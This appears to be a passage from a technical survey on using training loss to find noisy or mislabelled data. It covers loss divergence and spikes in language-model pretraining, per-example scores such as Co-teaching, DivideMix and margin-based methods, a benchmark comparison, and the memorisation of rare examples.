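The same data can have a low loss under one configuration and a high loss under another. Tan and colleagues fitted two adapters of about 410,000 parameters each to Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained both on 1,200 random sequences at a learning rate of 0.003. The adapter on the layers that process each token position separately had stored 92 per cent of the information after 8,000 steps and 94 per cent after 16,000. The adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 21 per cent in a run of 4,000 steps but nothing in runs of 8,000 or 16,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, the attention adapter stored about 0.5 bits per parameter in the longest run. The adapter's placement and the learning rate made the difference, though someone who saw only the failed runs might have blamed the data.

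A plateau can look like a lack of capacity when a single fixed number is responsible. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained base model and to one with random weights, and it stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the first and 0.71 on the second. The scale of the random model's output layer caused this gap, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that an adapter needs the features a model acquires in pretraining. The scale was so small that the largest possible score for a token was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero. Softmax turns that into a probability of about 2 per cent, so the loss on a token could not fall below about 3.9 nats however long the adapter trained. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, storage on the random model rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on the pretrained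 one.

A control run can expose such problems. If the loss also stalls when the same model is trained with the same settings on data known to be sound, the suspect data is probably not the cause.

### When noise makes the loss diverge

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) used such controls to test whether noise can make the loss rise and stay high. They trained language models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters from scratch on part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4, with random tokens mixed in. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps, which excludes brief spikes from which the model recovers.

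The researchers repeated every setting with 20 random seeds, because identical settings can produce different outcomes. For example, two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15 per cent noise diverged. On clean text, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size. The noise was therefore necessary for the divergences, though not necessarily sufficient.

Drawing the noise from fewer different tokens strongly increased how often training diverged. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a model of 540 million parameters with 55 per cent noise, using sets of 5, 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 or all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The choice of which five tokens to use made almost no difference. Some sets contained tokens that appear about 12 million times each in the clean text, and others contained tokens that never appear there, but the correlation between frequency and divergence was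 only 0.125. Noise inserted between the original tokens did more harm than noise that replaced them.

Noise made of five tokens caused the most divergences, and it also has the lowest noise floor of the six kinds, at 1.6 nats compared with 12.2 for noise drawn from the full vocabulary. A filter that removes the examples with the highest loss would therefore tend to keep the noise most likely to make the run diverge.

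Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. Zhang and colleagues widened a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters with little effect on how often it diverged. When they kept the width fixed and increased the depth from 5 layers to 35, the models diverged much more often, even though the largest had only 2.5 billion parameters, fewer than the widest ten-layer model. At 35 layers, 15 per cent of runs diverged with 5 per cent noise. None of the runs of the ten-layer model with 540 million parameters diverged at 30 per cent noise, but all 20 did at 70 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

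A learning rate that is too high can also make the loss diverge, and Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two causes apart. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer multiplies a query vector from one by a key vector from the other. The result, an attention logit, determines how much the first token draws on the second. If one logit is far larger than the rest, the first token draws almost entirely on a single token and training becomes unstable.

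They compared noisy runs at a fixed learning rate with clean runs at higher learning rates, choosing the noise levels and learning rates so that both groups diverged about equally often. They recorded each run's largest attention logit at step 1,000. Clean runs began to diverge once this value passed about 4,000. Noisy runs began to diverge at about 1,800, and their largest logit stayed below 4,000 even at noise levels where every run diverged. A diverging run with a value between the two thresholds therefore probably has a problem with its data. The same thresholds held for the larger models they checked.

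Both thresholds describe settings rather than single runs. Above them, at least one of the 20 seeds diverged, but others could remain stable. The thresholds also depend on the time of measurement. The earlier work set the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000 at step 2,000. A different training schedule would require new values.

The models in these experiments lacked a common safeguard, QK-layernorm, which rescales the query and key vectors before the layer multiplies them and so keeps the logits from growing too large. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged at any noise level, including 70 per cent. A stable loss is therefore weak evidence of clean data in a model with this safeguard. Even among stable runs, those with more noise had a higher loss on the clean tokens. Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible and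 using QK-layernorm where it is not.

These experiments trained models from scratch, while adaptation usually involves lower learning rates and much shorter runs, so the rates of divergence probably don't carry over. But the experiments show that noise and architecture can together cause a failure that looks like a badly chosen learning rate.

### An experiment in which noise did little

An earlier experiment suggested that random noise hardly matters. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text containing 1, 5 or 20 per cent random tokens. No run collapsed, and the loss on clean held-out text was only 0.2 per cent higher with 5 per cent noise than without noise, and about 1 per cent higher with 20 per cent noise. The loss on the noise itself fell very slowly, as it must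 for a loss alarm to work.

Zhang and colleagues object that the earlier study tested only one narrow kind of noise, drawn from the full vocabulary, which was the least harmful kind in their own experiments. The study also used smaller models and at most 20 per cent noise, which is below the level at which any of the 540-million-parameter models diverged. So the two sets of results are compatible, but the earlier results don't justify a general claim that random noise is harmless.

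The placement of the noise may also matter. Ru and colleagues treat their dataset as clean text plus separate noise, and their theoretical explanation assumes that no opening stretch of noise could also begin a clean text. A model can then recognise noise from its context and predict it badly without changing its predictions for real text. Zhang and colleagues put noise inside documents, where real and random tokens share a context. Neither paper tests whether placement explains part of the difference.

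Ru and colleagues also tried noise with a lower floor. They drew 5 per cent of the tokens from a bell curve over the token IDs with a standard deviation of 500, which gives a floor of about 7.6 nats, against about 10.8 for their uniform noise. As predicted, the model reached a lower loss on both this noise and clean text. But a linear classifier trained on the model's features averaged 69.8 per cent accuracy over four text-classification tasks, compared with 71.1 per cent with uniform noise and 71.2 per cent without noise. The gap disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network, so this is only weak evidence that noise with a lower loss can do more damage.

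### Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers of large language models often see the training loss jump suddenly and then recover. Such a spike doesn't necessarily mean that the data in the current batch (the examples used for a single update) is bad. Google's developers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) reports that they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

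*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the batches that coincided with spikes in an earlier model contained many long runs of repeated text. But a sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model, or in the same model trained on reshuffled data. The same sequences also appeared in batches without a spike. Walsh and colleagues removed every document in which a pattern of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and made the training program ignore any such passages that remained. These two changes reduced the number of spikes in the size of the gradient but did not eliminate them.

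Changes that did not involve the data also reduced instability. Walsh and colleagues measured instability as the percentage of steps at which a value lies at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. In a test run designed to produce spikes, changing how the initial parameters were chosen lowered this score for the gradient from 0.40 to 0.03 and eliminated the loss spikes.

Repetition in the data can raise or lower the loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of that language model's training to data that included sequences with one token repeated throughout. The lowest achievable loss on such sequences is near zero, so a model that had learned to recognise repetition should predict them easily. Later in the same run, clusters of duplicate documents caused regular dips in the loss.

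Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether removing the offending data prevents loss spikes. During a brief spike, a few tokens had losses above 100 nats, over nine times the loss from guessing uniformly across the vocabulary. Ignoring as little as 0.2 per cent of tokens made the major spikes disappear, but the model then learned less well overall. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Giving the normalisation layers trainable scaling factors, with the same seeds and other settings, made the spikes much less severe.

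Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length before the loss rises permanently, and traced it to rounding. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each parameter's update separately, which can make the scores for all tokens drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. But many training programs use a 16-bit number format in which values between 256 and 512 are two apart, so scores of 300 and 301 can become equal. As the scores grow, rounding erases the differences between them. In models with 28 million parameters, runs that computed the output layer in 16-bit numbers eventually diverged, while a run with 32-bit numbers remained stable.

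Even a routine change of settings can cause a loss spike. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. *COPUS* reports spikes when the batch size and the learning rate increase together during a run, because the average still reflects the earlier gradients, which makes the updates too large for a few steps.

It is also unclear how much warning developers can expect. In experiments by Walsh and colleagues, jumps in the gradient often came before spikes in the loss. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, found that the size of the gradient gave little warning.

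*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. When the model's developers detected a spike, they skipped the update and randomly reinserted the same examples into later batches. This kept sound examples that had contributed to a spike only because of the optimiser's state at the time. An example that triggers another spike is a better candidate for removal than one that did so only once.

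## Scoring single examples by their loss

A loss alarm screens single examples by scoring each one and flagging those with the highest scores. The simplest score is the current loss, but it misses wrong labels that the model has memorised and flags examples that are clean but hard. Researchers have built better scores from the same training run, most of which fix a single weakness. Some scores also subtract a reference model's loss on the same example. How many examples to flag is a separate choice.

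### Keeping the lowest losses in each batch

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, use the loss during training to decide which examples the network learns from. For each batch, the program computes every loss and trains only on the examples with the lowest ones. In epoch T it keeps the share

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1)

where τ is the share of wrong labels in the dataset and T_k is 10. With 20 per cent wrong labels and batches of 128, the program keeps about 115 examples per batch in epoch 5 and about 102 from epoch 10 onwards. It drops few at first because the losses of a barely trained network reveal little about the labels. It then drops more, so that most wrong labels are gone before the network can memorise them.

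A network that selects its own training examples by their low loss reinforces its mistakes. Once it selects an example with a wrong label, training lowers that example's loss, which makes the network more likely to select it again. Han and colleagues therefore train two networks from different random starts, and each selects the examples for the other. If one network has begun to fit a wrong label and selects that example, the selection affects the other network's next update rather than its own.

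On handwritten digits with half of the labels randomised, this raised test accuracy from 66.1 per cent with ordinary training to 91.3 per cent. With a fifth randomised, accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.3 per cent, but two methods that estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class reached 98.3 and 98.8 per cent. These accuracies are for the finished classifier, so they show only indirectly how well the loss picked out the wrong labels.

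The method needs to know the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is given or can be estimated from validation data. It also drops the same share of every batch. If 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, a batch of 128 contains 26 wrong ones on average, but the number varies by chance from about 17 to 35 in most batches. Because the method always drops 26 examples, it keeps some wrong labels in some batches and drops some correct ones in others.

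### Fitting two groups to the losses

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, avoid both problems by looking at the whole dataset after each epoch. They model the losses of all examples as a mixture of two bell curves, one for low losses and one for high losses. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation, finds the curves by alternating between two steps: it estimates how likely each example is to belong to each curve, then refits the curves. The probability that an example with loss ℓ has a correct label is then

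w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ))

where N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the low and the high curve at ℓ, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of examples under each.

As an invented example, suppose the losses of 80 per cent of the examples follow a curve with mean 0.3 nats and standard deviation 0.3, and the rest follow a curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. An example with a loss of 1.0 then has an 87 per cent chance of being correctly labelled, and one with a loss of 1.5 has a 1 per cent chance. Li and colleagues usually treat a label as correct if this probability, w, is at least 0.5, so the cut-off here is about 1.2 nats. The mixture hardly changes the order of the examples, but it provides a cut-off that adjusts to the losses, so nobody has to supply the share of wrong labels.

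As in Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each divides the data for the other. The flagged examples stay in training, but the networks replace their labels with predicted ones.

The mixture fails when the losses don't form two groups. Li and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, in which wrong labels come only from similar classes, such as "horse" for a deer. During the first ten epochs, when the network trains on all the data, it fits these wrong labels and becomes overconfident. Most losses are then near zero, so the mixture can't separate the wrong labels from the rest.

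To fix this, they subtract the entropy of the network's prediction, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, from the cross-entropy during those first epochs, which rewards the network for spreading its probability across classes. With ten classes, the combined loss is lowest when the supplied label has a probability of about 0.48. Pushing that probability closer to 1 would raise the loss, so the cross-entropy losses spread out enough for the mixture to work. The loss alarm here depends on a deliberate change to training that an ordinary run would not include.

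### Averaging over epochs

Both methods use the loss at a single moment, so they depend on measuring it before the network memorises the wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several scores that combine all epochs instead. O2U-Net uses the mean loss over E epochs:

score = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_E) / E

Suppose a model assigns a wrong label probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95 in four successive epochs, and a correct label 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9. In the last epoch, the wrong label has the lower loss, 0.05 nats against 0.11. But its mean loss over the four epochs is higher, 1.64 nats against 0.39, because the mean includes the early epochs, when its loss was high.

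The mean loss can also mislead, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and one bad epoch can outweigh several good ones. If a label has a probability of 0.001 in the first epoch and 0.9 in the next three, its mean loss is 1.81 nats. A label that stays at 0.2 throughout has a mean loss of 1.61 nats, so it looks less suspect even though its probability never rose.

Dataset Cartography repairs this by averaging the label's probabilities p_t instead of the losses. Pickler and colleagues turn the average back into a loss:

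score = −ln((p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E)

The first label now scores 0.39 and the second 1.61. An epoch in which the probability is almost zero can lower the average by at most 1/E, no matter how large the loss is in that epoch.

### Comparing the label with its strongest rival

All the scores so far depend only on the probability of the supplied label, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) gives an example in which a correct label therefore has a higher loss than a wrong one. One image has probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for three classes, and is correctly labeled as the first. Another has probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and is wrongly labeled as the second. The loss is 1.08 nats for the correct label and 0.92 for the wrong one. The probabilities in the paper are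 class frequencies among similar images, but the loss is calculated the same way from a network's predictions.

AUM (area under the margin) compares the label with its strongest rival. It uses the logits, the class scores before softmax. If z_y is the logit of the supplied label, the margin in one epoch is

margin = (largest logit among the other classes) − z_y

The margin equals ln(p_rival/p_label), because the softmax normalising factor cancels. It is positive when the network prefers another class and negative when it prefers the label. In the example, the margin is −0.03 for the correct label and +0.41 for the wrong one, so the wrong label correctly gets the more suspect score. AUM averages the margin over epochs, but its original definition uses the opposite sign, so low values are suspect.

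The margin helps when there are many classes. With only two, the other class has all the probability not given to the label, so the margin and the loss rank examples identically within an epoch. On both two-class datasets that Pickler and colleagues tested, the last epoch's loss and margin missed exactly the same share of errors.

Logits have no limit either, so a single epoch can dominate the average margin. Pickler and colleagues propose averaging the probabilities of all classes over the epochs first and computing the margin from the averages:

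score = ln(average p_rival) − ln(average p_label)

Averaging may also help with hard examples. If a correctly labelled cat looks like a dog in one epoch and a fox in the next, averaging splits the rival's probability between the two. A cat labelled "truck" has the same rival, "cat", in every epoch, so the rival's probability is not split. The program has to keep a running total for every class, which is a small burden with ten classes but a large one for a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

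### A common test for the scores

New scores usually come with a comparison against one or two older ones, often with different measures. Pickler and colleagues break the methods into parts so that they can change one part at a time. They describe each method by three choices:

- The gathering strategy determines whether the network that scores an example has also trained on it (in-sample) or not (out-of-sample). Out-of-sample scoring of a whole dataset takes cross-validation: splitting the data into parts and training one network for each part on all the others.
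- The disagreement measure compares a prediction with the label, as the cross-entropy and the margin do.
- The aggregation method turns the values from all epochs into one score, for example by taking the last value or the mean.

Co-teaching and DivideMix, for example, use in-sample cross-entropy from the latest epoch. O2U-Net differs only in how it combines scores across epochs, while AUM also differs in how it measures disagreement between the prediction and the label.

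The benchmark covers 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data. In 13 of them, Pickler and colleagues introduced the label errors deliberately. Symmetric noise spreads a class's wrong labels evenly over the other classes, and pairflip noise moves them all to one other class. The remaining four use real errors: two sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, clothing pictures from the web (Clothing1M) and food pictures (Food-101N).

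Every method flags exactly as many examples as have wrong labels, and the benchmark measures the share of wrong labels it misses. If M labels are wrong and H of the M flags are right, the method misses M − H wrong labels and raises M − H false alarms. The result, (M − H)/M, is therefore both the share of wrong labels missed and the share of flags that are wrong. In the running example with 200 wrong labels, a result of 10 per cent means 20 misses and 20 false alarms. Flagging at random misses, on average, a share equal to the share of correct labels, which is 80 per cent when 20 per cent are wrong.

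The table gives the percentage of errors missed. "Last loss" is the cross-entropy at the final epoch, and the last column is the score that Pickler and colleagues propose.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Random flags | Last loss | Mean loss | Averaged probability | Mean margin | Averaged probabilities with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 80.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
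| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 80.0 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 80.0 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 80.0 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 9.0% | 91.0 | 33.9 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40.2% | 59.8 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38.3% | 61.7 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
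| Food-101N, 18.5% | 81.5 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 35.1 |

With symmetric noise, all the scores work well and the choice matters little. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes) with pairflip noise, nearly half of the flags based on the last loss are wrong, compared with fewer than a fifth of those based on the proposed score. Most of that gain comes from the margin. Using the margin at the last epoch alone lowers the share of wrong flags from 49.3 to 29.6 per cent, while averaging probabilities without the margin lowers it only to 41.4 per cent. Averaging the losses doesn't reliably help, and it did worse than the last loss in two of the eight rows.

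The conditions of the comparison favoured the last loss. Pickler and colleagues chose the length of each training run to maximise accuracy on separate data with the same kind of wrong labels, so most runs stopped before the network had memorised much. The last loss did far worse when the network had memorised more. On a tabular dataset of human activities with 20 per cent wrong labels, it missed 33.9 per cent of the errors, while the mean loss missed only 5.5 per cent.

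Simple averages can do almost as well as elaborate ones. Counting the epochs in which the network's top class differs from the label gave 5.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise and 17.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, level with or better than the proposed score. Recording only the first epoch in which the top class matches the label gave 22.0 and 25.8 per cent. Predictions fluctuate during training, so a single chance match can make a wrong label look correct, but it barely changes a count over all epochs.

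Pickler and colleagues' own results don't quite support their claim that the combination is near-optimal in all 17 settings. On the human-activity data it missed 8.3 per cent of the errors, against 3.9 for a method that clusters loss curves, and on a dataset of fetal heart recordings it missed 30.6 per cent, against 20.9. The margin also did worse than plain averaged probability on Food-101N, for reasons they could not identify. Still, the clustering methods did badly on many image datasets, so the combination is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know what kind of errors to expect.

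Cross-validation made detection worse in most of the settings Pickler and colleagues tested, although in principle it should stop memorisation from affecting the scores, because no network scores an example it has trained on. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, the mean margin missed 18.7 per cent of the errors with cross-validation and 8.3 per cent without it. They suggest that this happens because each network trains on less data and because one network may be more confident than another, so their scores aren't comparable, but they did not test either explanation. Cross-validation did improve the last-epoch scores on three tabular datasets where the networks had memorised many wrong labels, but averaging in-sample scores helped more.

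They also tried choosing the range of epochs using a tenth of the training data, for which they knew which labels were wrong. On the human-activity data, this cut the errors missed by the last loss from 32.7 to 3.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, it cut the errors missed by the proposed score only from 7.2 to 5.9 per cent. A good average therefore avoids most of the label checking that a single-epoch score would need.

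The benchmark doesn't include text or transformers, and it excludes methods that rely on outside pretrained models. Its ranking of the scores may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

### Why human errors are harder to find

Pairflip noise is harder to detect than symmetric noise because all the wrong labels within a class are the same. Suppose that 20 per cent of the cat photographs in a dataset with 100 classes have a wrong label, and that a network has memorised no examples and predicts labels for these photographs in the proportions in which they occur. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, so a correct label has a loss of 0.22 nats. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the 99 other classes, each has a probability of about 0.002 and a loss of 6.2 nats. If all the wrong labels are "dog", the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, and their loss is 1.6 nats.

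In a dataset with 100 classes, many correctly labelled examples can have a loss above 1.6 nats. If the network gives a blurry picture of a shrew a probability of 0.15 for "shrew" and at most 0.1 for any other class, the loss is 1.9 nats. Ranking by loss would place this correctly labelled picture above the cats labelled "dog". Ranking by margin places the cats higher, since their margin is +1.4 and the shrew's is −0.4. Pickler and colleagues similarly attribute the margin's success to the way it picks out examples the network confuses between two particular classes.

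Scores usually fail when most of the labels in a class are wrong, because the network learns the wrong label as the rule and the correct ones as exceptions. In one of the 14 classes of Clothing1M, 1,185 of the labels that Pickler and colleagues could check were wrong and 149 were right. Most methods did no better than chance on that class.

Human errors also depend on the picture. People label a cat as a dog when it looks like a dog, and a network is likely to give the wrong label a high probability for the same reason. On CIFAR-10 with 40.2 per cent wrong human labels, the proposed score missed 12.6 per cent of the errors, more than twice the 5.7 per cent it missed with 50 per cent symmetric noise. With 9.0 per cent wrong human labels, almost a quarter of its flags were wrong.

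Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to adaptation. They trained only a new output layer on noisy labels, using fixed image features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures. They then compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors found and the share of flags that are right. If a detector flags exactly as many examples as have wrong labels, the two shares are equal and F1 is 100 per cent minus the share of errors missed. The table gives F1 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

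| Detector | 60% symmetric | 30% asymmetric | 40% dependent on the image | Human labels, about 16% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy sieve | 94.6 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 67.2 |
| Confident learning | 95.0 | 77.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Ranking by neighbours | 96.7 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 87.5 |

The sieve, which removes examples with a high cross-entropy loss, nearly matched the other methods on symmetric noise but almost completely failed on asymmetric noise. The columns also differ in their share of wrong labels. The sieve sets its own cut-off, so a low F1 can come from a bad cut-off as well as a bad ranking. Confident learning uses the same features and a trained output layer, but it compares each probability with a threshold for its class. Its much better result suggests that the predictions still contained useful information about which labels were wrong.

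Zhu and colleagues rank images by their neighbours rather than by a loss. For each image, they collect the labels of the ten images with the most similar features and check how well the image's own label fits them. The method doesn't train on the noisy labels, so it can't memorise them, but its results depend heavily on the features. On the human labels, F1 was 98.4 per cent with features from a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, but 60.0 per cent with features from a network trained without labels on CIFAR-100. The method would also miss a wrong label that most of the neighbours share.

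### Whole loss curves in video and medical images

Two studies from 2026 apply averaging over training to data where experts' time is expensive. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) look for errors in videos in which every frame has a label. They train a network for 200 epochs, save a copy after each one, and average a frame's loss over all the copies. They score only frames from videos outside the training set, so the score is an average held-out loss, and a high value can't be due to the network being slow to memorise the frame.

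The main test used Cholec80, a set of 80 videos of gallbladder operations divided into seven phases. Alwis and colleagues mislabelled the phase in stretches of ten test videos. In ten others they swapped two neighbouring phases along with their labels, so each frame still matched its label but the order was wrong. The average loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 92.0 per cent, against 81.8 for the loss of the final copy. For swapped phases, the average loss scored 78.5 and the final copy's loss scored 44.6, slightly worse than chance.

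The type of network limits what the score can detect. A network that processed one frame at a time reached 98.4 per cent on wrong labels but only 48.1 on swapped phases, because each frame looked right by itself. Only a network that processes the sequence can have a high loss on a frame because it comes at the wrong time. Using only every tenth copy lowered the result for swapped phases from 78.5 to 52.3 per cent, so storing fewer copies may remove most of the benefit. The result for wrong labels fell less, from 92.0 to 85.7.

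On videos of people preparing food and drink, the average loss did better than the final loss, but its results were modest. Its AUROC ranged from 57.3 to 70.2 per cent over five tasks, compared with 40.1 to 49.1 for the final loss and 55.0 to 66.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison that was built for such videos.

The errors on Cholec80 were artificial, and long stretches of wrong labels are probably easier to find than a phase boundary that an annotator placed a few seconds late. Alwis and colleagues also warn that rare events and unclear pictures raise the average loss, and they present the score as a way to choose frames for review. Checking a whole dataset this way requires cross-validation, which usually made results worse in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues. The video study didn't include an in-sample version, so it doesn't show which is better for video.

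The retinal study by Zhang and colleagues uses six features of the training loss curve but doesn't compare them with the mean loss alone, so it is unclear whether the other five help. Because there are only two classes, using the margin instead of the loss wouldn't change the order of the images within any epoch.

About half of its flags were wrong, mainly because correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by almost 16 to 1. The video scores would have the same problem in a dataset with few errors, but their AUROC wouldn't reflect it because AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are.

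The method was better at finding diseased eyes labelled as healthy than healthy eyes labelled as diseased. Zhang and colleagues had mislabelled 324 of each, and the method missed 50 of the diseased eyes and 110 of the healthy ones. Most of the uncorrected errors therefore train a screening model to classify healthy eyes as diseased.

When they corrected the labels of all flagged images, the share of wrong labels fell from 6.0 to 1.5 per cent. The best test accuracy of a retrained model rose from 95.93 to 96.50 per cent, close to the 96.57 per cent they obtained with entirely correct labels. The retrained model classified eight more of the 1,400 test images correctly, a gain that a different random seed might also produce.

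## Correct examples with a high loss

About half of the images flagged in the retinal study had correct labels. These false alarms count against premise 2, which holds that examples whose loss stays high are corrupted or out-of-distribution. Rare or ambiguous examples, facts new to the model, and answers in an unexpected form can all keep a high loss even when they are correct. Several methods for separating such examples from bad ones have had partial success.

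### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that an alarm catches 90 per cent of the 200 wrong labels in the running example and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. It then raises 180 + 490 = 670 flags, of which only 27 per cent are right. In general, if a share π of the labels is wrong, and the alarm flags a share r of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, then

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

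If 2,000 labels were wrong instead of 200, the same alarm would flag 1,800 of them and 400 correct examples, so 82 per cent of its flags would be right. With 200 wrong labels, f would have to fall to 1.8 per cent for half of the flags to be right.

Removing all 670 photographs would still reduce the share of wrong labels from 2 to 0.2 per cent, but it would also discard 490 correct photographs. Losing 5 per cent of the correct data at random would hardly matter. But the alarm selects the photographs that the network is slowest to fit, and these may have something in common. Suppose that 100 of the correct photographs show animals at night and that 80 of them are among the 490. Removal would leave only 20, and the network might never learn to recognise a fox at night.

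### Rare and ambiguous examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to fit such photographs to be accurate. He treats each class as a mixture of distinct groups, such as bird species in different settings. A few groups are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. Any dataset will therefore contain some groups with only one example. If nothing else in the data helps to predict that example's label, the model can fit it only by memorising it, and its loss stays high until then.

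Memorising the example pays off if its group turns up again. A group that makes up one in 10,000 photographs has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once in a dataset of 10,000, and one that makes up one in a million has a 1 per cent chance. But there may be far more groups of the very rare kind, and a single photograph doesn't reveal how common its group is. Feldman therefore calculates the average frequency of a group that appears once among n examples:

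τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is a group's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A model that gets the whole group wrong is wrong on a share α of future examples, so each lone example that it fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error rate. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups under a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are alone in their group. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15 per cent, and a model that doesn't fit the lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

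Feldman's argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to memorise it, so the model will memorise some errors. In a group with many examples, the others show which label is right, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. A high loss is therefore better evidence of an error when the example resembles many others than when it resembles none. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes more broadly that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. Feldman's argument supports this only where the group has a single example, because several examples with the same label are evidence that the label is right.

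In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images. They define an example's memorisation value as the probability that a network predicts the example's label after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. To estimate this, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 per cent of the 50,000 training images, and for each image compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. The memorisation value exceeded 0.25 for 18,099 images. Those with values near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Networks trained without them almost always got their labels wrong, so a loss alarm would probably flag all three kinds.

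Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that raised the accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent on the whole test set and from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent on the 888 test images.

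Part of this benefit comes from near-duplicates in CIFAR-100, which account for almost all the pairs with an effect above 40 points. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had a smaller effect, and most of these showed similar subjects but were not copies. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of them, including the mislabelled ones, lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random images.

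*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites supporting evidence from language tasks but says it is unclear whether the theory applies to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising errors may harm a model when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

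Another cause of high loss is ambiguity, which raises an example's noise floor. In their work on an entropy method for medical images, Li and colleagues note that an early melanoma can look like a harmless mole and that experienced dermatologists may disagree without a tissue sample. If 5 per cent of the pictures that look like a given one show melanoma, a correct label of "melanoma" has an expected loss of 3.0 nats. A threshold of 2.30 nats would flag it, although it may be the most important label in the dataset.

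### Facts new to the model

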